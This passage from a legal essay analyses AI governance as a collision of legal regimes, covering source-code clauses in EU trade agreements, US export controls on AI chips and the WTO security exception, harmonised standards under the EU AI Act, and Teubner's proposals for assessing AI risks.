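Negotiators have rewritten the clause in response to some of these objections. The EU-Singapore agreement, in force since February 2026 according to The Online Citizen's *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement establishing rules for cross-border digital trade* (2026), would make the invented case much easier, because if the company were in Singapore, the German authority could point to an exception written for regulators. The agreement also allows inspection before sale and private assessment bodies to which a government has delegated powers.

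The digital-rights network EDRi objects in *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings* that the exceptions remain subject to trade law's proportionality tests. This is true of the general exceptions. However, the exception for regulators requires a legitimate policy aim and safeguards against disclosure but does not require access to be necessary or proportionate. EDRi's objection about researchers is stronger, because the exception covers them only if they act for a public authority.

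EDRi also complains that the EU handles trade, digital policy and labour rights in separate committees and departments, with little coordination. Blome and colleagues give a similar explanation for why governments sign conflicting treaties. However, the same episode counts against the claim that no court stands above the regimes, because within the EU, at least, a court had the power to rule on part of the conflict. EU law lets the European Parliament ask the Court of Justice whether a planned trade agreement is compatible with the EU's treaties, including its Charter of Fundamental Rights. On 13 November 2025 the Parliament approved the Singapore agreement and voted against asking the Court.

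Other agreements are less accommodating. Shweta Kushe's *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (2026) says that the EU-India text, released in February 2026, lets authorities seek source code only for investigations, enforcement and similar proceedings. This leaves them, she argues, with no standing power to conduct routine audits or test systems before sale. Unlike India's agreement with Britain, the text does not explicitly mention "algorithmic accountability". Kushe calls the arrangement asymmetrical because the EU can still inspect systems under Article 74 of its AI Act. But Article 74 also works case by case, so part of the difference is that the EU has a detailed AI law. The agreement provides for a review after five years, when India could ask for broader powers.

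Support for the clauses has also weakened in the United States, once their strongest promoter. TACD, a forum of European and American consumer groups, notes that the United States dropped its support for source-code rules at the WTO in late 2023 to preserve room for domestic regulation. The e-commerce text from the WTO talks, released in July 2024, left out source code. The USMCA clause is still in place. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible outcome of that agreement's current review, though no government has published such a proposal.

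The source-code dispute has most of the features of a regime collision, since the rules reflect two conflicting social logics. A trade negotiator sees a demand for code as extortion, while an equality regulator, who may work for the same government, sees it as ordinary evidence. Yet the Singapore clause suggests that good drafting can settle much of the dispute, at least for public authorities. Fischer-Lescano and Teubner would presumably call this the weak compatibility they hope for. A lawyer unfamiliar with their theory could call it an effective exception clause, and the dispute gives little reason to prefer either description.

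### Export controls on AI chips

The second dispute has gone much worse. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. The US government said China could use the chips for surveillance and for its military, including weapons development. China complained to the WTO on 12 December 2022. It claimed, among other things, that the controls broke two basic rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods. One requires members to treat each other equally, and the other generally forbids them to restrict exports except through duties or taxes.

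The United States replied that national security was not a matter for WTO dispute settlement. It relies on Article XXI of the GATT, under which a member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations:

- The action relates to nuclear materials.
- The action relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
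- The member takes the action "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

How far a panel can review a security claim depends on how much of the provision the words "which it considers" cover. The United States reads them as covering all of it, which leaves a panel nothing to examine once a member invokes security. WTO panels have rejected this reading. In 2019, in a case Ukraine brought over Russian limits on goods in transit, a panel held that it could decide for itself whether one of the provision's three situations existed. The member then judges what is necessary, but it must act in good faith and its measures must have some plausible connection to the interest it names. Russia won because the panel found that relations between the two countries since 2014 amounted to an emergency.

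The United States lost on the same point in December 2022, when panels found that no such emergency justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. China filed its complaint about chips three days later. The United States appealed the rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the US government had blocked new judges. The rulings are not binding while under appeal. China's complaint has not produced a ruling.

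If a panel did hear it, the United States would have a stronger case than it had for steel. A data-centre chip can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks military targets, and the exception for indirect military supply might cover the second use. The panel would have to decide whether the exception also covers sales to an ordinary Chinese internet company. Trade lawyers have no special expertise in that question, and the evidence would probably be secret.

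### Licences, revenue and remote access

The US has since both tightened and loosened the controls. Brooke Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes how the Trump administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within earlier US limits. In August 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there in return for a 25% share.

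In 2026 the US government addressed ways around its chip export rules. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), it confirmed on 31 May that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. In November it addressed remote access. Katie McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could still use data centres abroad containing advanced chips that nobody could legally ship to China. Megaspeed International, which has an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access.

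The new rule, announced on 16 November, restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Derek Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Philip Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (2026) reports that the rule also gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. That discretion would make any WTO panel review harder, because the panel would have to judge individual decisions as well as the published rule.

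American security concerns now extend to AI from China. In November 2026 a US House report recommended limits on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### A contest between states

The chip dispute can be described as a regime collision. A trade lawyer sees an export restriction that must be justified, while a security official is concerned with a military risk that trade rules should not force the country to accept. Luhmann did not treat security as a separate function system, so the clash would be between the economy and politics.

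The territorial fragmentation that caused trouble for the theory earlier explains the chip dispute better than a collision between trade and security does. The United States wants to stay ahead of China in AI, and China wants the chips. Each government appeals to free trade or to security depending on which helps it at the time. China, for example, cited national security when it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, in 2023. The revenue deals are also hard to explain by security alone, because taking a share of the proceeds does not make a chip less useful to an army. If two separate logics were driving the dispute, officials in the same field should agree across the Pacific more often than they do.

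The dispute over Article XXI best fits Fischer-Lescano and Teubner's theory. On paper, the article is a conflict rule that sets out when trade law gives way to security. But it lacks the acceptance that Blome and colleagues say such rules need, because WTO panels and the United States disagree about who may apply it. The panels say they can check whether its conditions are met, the United States says they cannot, and there is no working court of appeal to settle the question. A clearer text might help a little, as it did for source code, but not much while the losing government can block enforcement of a ruling.

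## Technical standards, fundamental rights and proposed conflict rules for AI

In EU standard-setting, unlike in the dispute over Article XXI, a public institution has the accepted power to make the final decision. The AI Act states what providers of high-risk systems must achieve, such as controlling risks to fundamental rights, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985. Older harmonised standards mostly deal with physical safety, for example in toys and machines, and a right to equal treatment is harder to turn into a specification.

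### How a standard gets its legal effect

CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, write the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission says that it requests the standards, sends officials to the committee as non-voting observers, and reviews the finished texts, but has no power to dictate their technical content. If a standard passes the review, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

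From then on, authorities presume that a system built to the standard complies with the Act. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, as the European Commission notes in its draft request to the two bodies. An authority can still show that a particular system breaks the law. Companies may ignore harmonised standards, but they must then prove compliance in their own way. For hiring tools and most other listed high-risk uses, the Act also lets providers assess their own systems before sale. The standard may therefore be the most detailed check on such a tool before an employer starts using it.

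### From a right to a test

The Act itself begins to turn a right into a specification by requiring providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to prevent or correct them. A standard then has to explain how to do this. For the invented hiring tool from Leeds, it might specify which groups to compare, what to measure and how large a gap is acceptable.

Each of these is a choice about equality as well as engineering. One test could require the tool to shortlist the same share of men and women. Another could require it to reject suitable applicants and accept unsuitable ones at the same rates in both groups. If the share of suitable applicants differs between the groups, no tool that works better than chance can pass both tests. A court hearing a discrimination claim would also ask whether the employer can justify the gap, which depends on the job.

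The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes this more difficult. Under it, tests should be reproducible, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the standard should avoid interpreting the law. But a numerical limit on the gap between men and women interprets discrimination law, whatever its drafters call it. The drafters could instead tell companies only to measure, record and explain the gap. Each company would then decide how much inequality to accept, at least until an authority or a court disagreed.

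Engineers reconstruct equal treatment as a property they can measure. In Fischer-Lescano and Teubner's theory this is re-entry, although the Commission does not use that term. The reconstruction works well for measuring the size of a gap but poorly for judging whether the gap is justified.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. Outsiders can't easily check this because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs them, and the Commission says it has no official figures on the interests the experts represent. The complaint relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in 2016 and held in 2024 that the public must have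 access to them. The Commission replies that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard.

The Commission also defends industry's role by arguing that the work needs technical experts and that companies are the main users of the standards. This defence is reasonable for testing, but it partly concedes the objection about rights, because an engineer who knows how to measure a gap between men and women has no special authority to decide how large a gap women should have to accept.

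A stronger reply is that trade unions, consumer groups and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, also have representatives on the committee. According to a survey launched in March 2025, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of its experts. That figure is less reassuring because the independents do not have to name their clients, as Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to do. National governments and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

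The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman finds no maladministration and considers the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but suggests ways to make it more transparent. This largely answers the charge that private bodies make law without public control, but leaves open whether the reviewers know enough about rights. For a trial review in February 2025, the Commission used about a dozen officials from its digital-policy department and its research centre, and its reply mentions no reviewers from the departments that deal with justice or equality.

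### International standards and a different idea of risk

Trade law complicates the choice of standard. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for pursuing a legitimate aim. A regulation that has such an aim and follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. An exporter then has one specification to meet instead of many. The agreement covers goods, so it clearly applies to AI in a medical device but less clearly to a hiring tool sold as an online service.

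An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already exists. The Commission considered whether it could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system and decided that it could not, because the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk". In ISO's vocabulary, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company that thinks mainly about its own objectives might treat a biased hiring tool as a small risk if lawsuits are unlikely, while under the Act the harm to the women counts whether or not they sue. (ISO/IEC 42001 does also ask companies to assess effects on individuals and society, so the contrast is not absolute.)

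If another country challenged this choice at the WTO, the EU would argue that the international standard is inappropriate for protecting rights. It would have a fair chance, because in an earlier dispute over the labelling of sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body made the complaining country prove that the international standard was suitable. The disagreement fits the idea of a regime collision better than the chip dispute does, because people trained in corporate management and people trained in product safety use the same word for different concerns.

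### Late standards and postponed duties

The European standards are very late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives a new target of the last quarter of 2026. The Commission pressed the committee again at a meeting in Copenhagen that November, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

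The first standard, on quality management, was published in October 2026, when the others were still in development. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that publication alone gives companies no presumption of conformity, because review and citation come afterwards. By October, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points instead to a code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity either.

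The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of standards and other guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

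There was also political pressure to reduce the burden on companies. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, link the wider debate to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. They interviewed companies and civil society groups in autumn 2025 and found that both wanted harmonised standards and timely guidance, although civil society groups feared that "simplification" would weaken rights. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. On that view, delivering the standards on time would not have solved the main problem.

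According to the trade body Leaseurope, the Commission originally wanted to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for listed uses. This would have let two private organisations partly determine when public duties began. The legislators chose fixed dates instead.

EU lawmakers also added something close to conflicts law, though the regulation does not use the term. If sector-specific law, such as that on medical devices, already protects health, safety or rights as well as the AI Act does, the Commission may limit the Act's overlapping requirements. The regulation also requires rights authorities and market surveillance authorities to cooperate when a rights authority needs documents about an AI system. These rules resemble the deference and mutual observation that Fischer-Lescano and Teubner's followers want between regimes. Such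 rules are easier to write within the EU, where one legislature can bind both regimes.

### Teubner's proposal for assessing AI risks

In his 2025 article in European Law Open, Teubner wants to bring the conflicting social logics into the procedure. None of its 79 notes cites *Regime-Collisions*, but the article develops the same ideas, including re-entry and a conflicts law between function systems. His model is comitology, the EU practice in which committees of national experts oversee how the Commission carries out EU laws. Joerges values these committees because they make states cooperate and take account of each other. Teubner proposes an "inter-systemic" version in which the EU negotiates with sectors of society. In his example, ChatGPT and similar programs, the EU would negotiate with the companies that produce them.

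He wants the committee to hear from people who speak for those whom AI might harm, as well as from those companies, and to be able to reverse its decisions when knowledge or social preferences change. Following Poul Kjaer, who took the EU's chemicals regulation as a model, he wants separate evaluations of AI's effects on the environment and health, on the economy, and on society. A neutral institution would complement these evaluations and relieve the political overload.

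In a single negotiation, the participants can trade a finding about health for an economic concession before anyone outside hears of it. Separate evaluations could prevent this by putting the health finding on record first.

### Testing it on the risk-management standard

Teubner does not apply this proposal to harmonised standards, but the committee's planned standard on AI risk management is a good test of it. The table uses the groups that the European Commission lists as taking part, with hiring tools as the example.

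| Evaluation | Who could speak for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | ECOS, a coalition of environmental groups | It seems to follow the work without joining the technical discussions |
| Health | No specialist health group on the list | Someone would have to recruit one |
| Economy | Companies, and Small Business Standards for smaller firms | Large and small firms may want different things |
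| Society | Trade unions, consumer groups and Equinet | Unions speak mainly for people who already have jobs, not rejected applicants |

Teubner treats fundamental rights as a limit on the whole procedure and gives them no evaluation of their own, although they are one of the main things the AI Act protects. For this standard, it would be better to add a rights evaluation by people who handle discrimination cases. The committee would also have to disclose whom its experts work for, since otherwise nobody could tell which interest or logic an expert represents.

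A deadlock is harder to deal with. Suppose the economic evaluators accept a limit on the gap between men and women that the rights evaluators reject. Teubner does not say who the neutral institution would be or how it would decide. If the majority view prevailed, the rights evaluators could lose on their own subject. If each group had a veto, companies could block a standard they disliked. The Commission is the obvious candidate to decide, but in Teubner's plan the EU is one of the negotiating parties. The Court of Justice is more independent, but it would usually become involved only after the standard was in use.

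In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed draft standards. This is a sensible way to save time, but it gives more influence to people whose employers could afford to send them.

The strongest party owes part of its strength to money. The EU pays the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, for standards work on all subjects, including AI. Separate evaluations would stop a large company from watering down the rights evaluators' report before publication, but they would still need test results and data that the company holds. Teubner's answer to unequal power is constitutional rights that bind private bodies, but these would help a rejected applicant only if she learned of the bias and could afford to sue.

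The Commission's power to refuse citation is a stronger check, and the fixed dates make a refusal more credible. If the duties apply in December 2027 with or without standards, companies have good reason to want a standard that passes the review. But the EU has already postponed the duties once, and a company that expects another delay has less reason to compromise. The Commission can also write its own common specifications to replace missing or deficient standards, although in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

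### Law and code

Teubner makes a separate proposal for software. He argues that EU digital rules often fail in practice because they take effect only once they are translated into code, and they are translated poorly. He draws on the "algorithmic constitutionalism" of Oren Perez and Nurit Wimer, which divides a system into two levels of code. The lower level handles ordinary tasks, such as deciding which posts a platform removes. The upper level holds the system's core principles and protects them from changes by the algorithm itself. It also monitors the lower level and can correct it in real time.

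Perez and Wimer add human deliberation, because people's preferences are often unclear and calculation alone cannot settle them. An outside body, such as an arbitration court, or the platform's users could deliberate. Suppose a platform's upper level forbids removing posts in one dialect more often than similar posts in another. If a gap in removal rates appeared, the system could pause the removals and send some of the posts to an outside panel, whose decision would guide the software.

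Teubner would place a legal duty on both EU law and the digital code system to recognise each other's rules as valid. He calls the result a mutual re-entry. But software cannot owe a legal duty, so in practice the duty would fall on the company that runs it. Recognition would also give that company's rules a legal standing they now lack. Courts already recognise private contracts within limits set by public law, and code would need similar limits.

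The two levels suit ordinary software better than modern AI models, because a model's principles are not written in separate lines of code. The upper level would probably have to be another program that checks the model's output. Someone would still have to specify for that program what counts as unfair, which is the problem the drafters of the hiring standard face.

### When the boundaries blur

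Fischer-Lescano and Teubner worry about regimes that stay too separate. Recent American legal scholarship describes almost the opposite problem, "inter-regime doctrinal collapse", in information privacy law and copyright law, which both govern the data that companies use to train AI. When the boundary between the two blurs, a company can choose whichever legal description suits it. It may argue that data is public enough to collect from the web, and later that the same data is too private to disclose.

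Companies exploit the collapse in two main ways. Some buy data from other businesses without involving the people the data is about. Others ask their users for broad consent in privacy policies and terms of service. Suppose a photo-sharing site sells its archive to an AI developer. A copyright lawyer would ask whether the photographers licensed the pictures, and a privacy lawyer would ask whether the people in them agreed. If the site treats one click by the photographer as answering both questions, the people in the pictures have had no say.

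The proposed remedy is a "law of collapse" that borrows from conflict of laws and legal pluralism, as Fischer-Lescano and Teubner's remedy does. But the two bodies of law here are regimes in a looser sense than theirs. The same American courts can hear both kinds of claim, and Congress could change either body of law, so an authority above both could settle the conflict. What companies gain is also more prominent in the argument, which includes the claim that the present situation favours established firms. Chesterman found this kind of explanation missing in Maas.

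The photographs also illustrate a danger in re-entry. Copyright law could take account of privacy by treating it as one more permission to buy as part of a licence. That would count as re-entry, yet the people in the pictures could still have no say.
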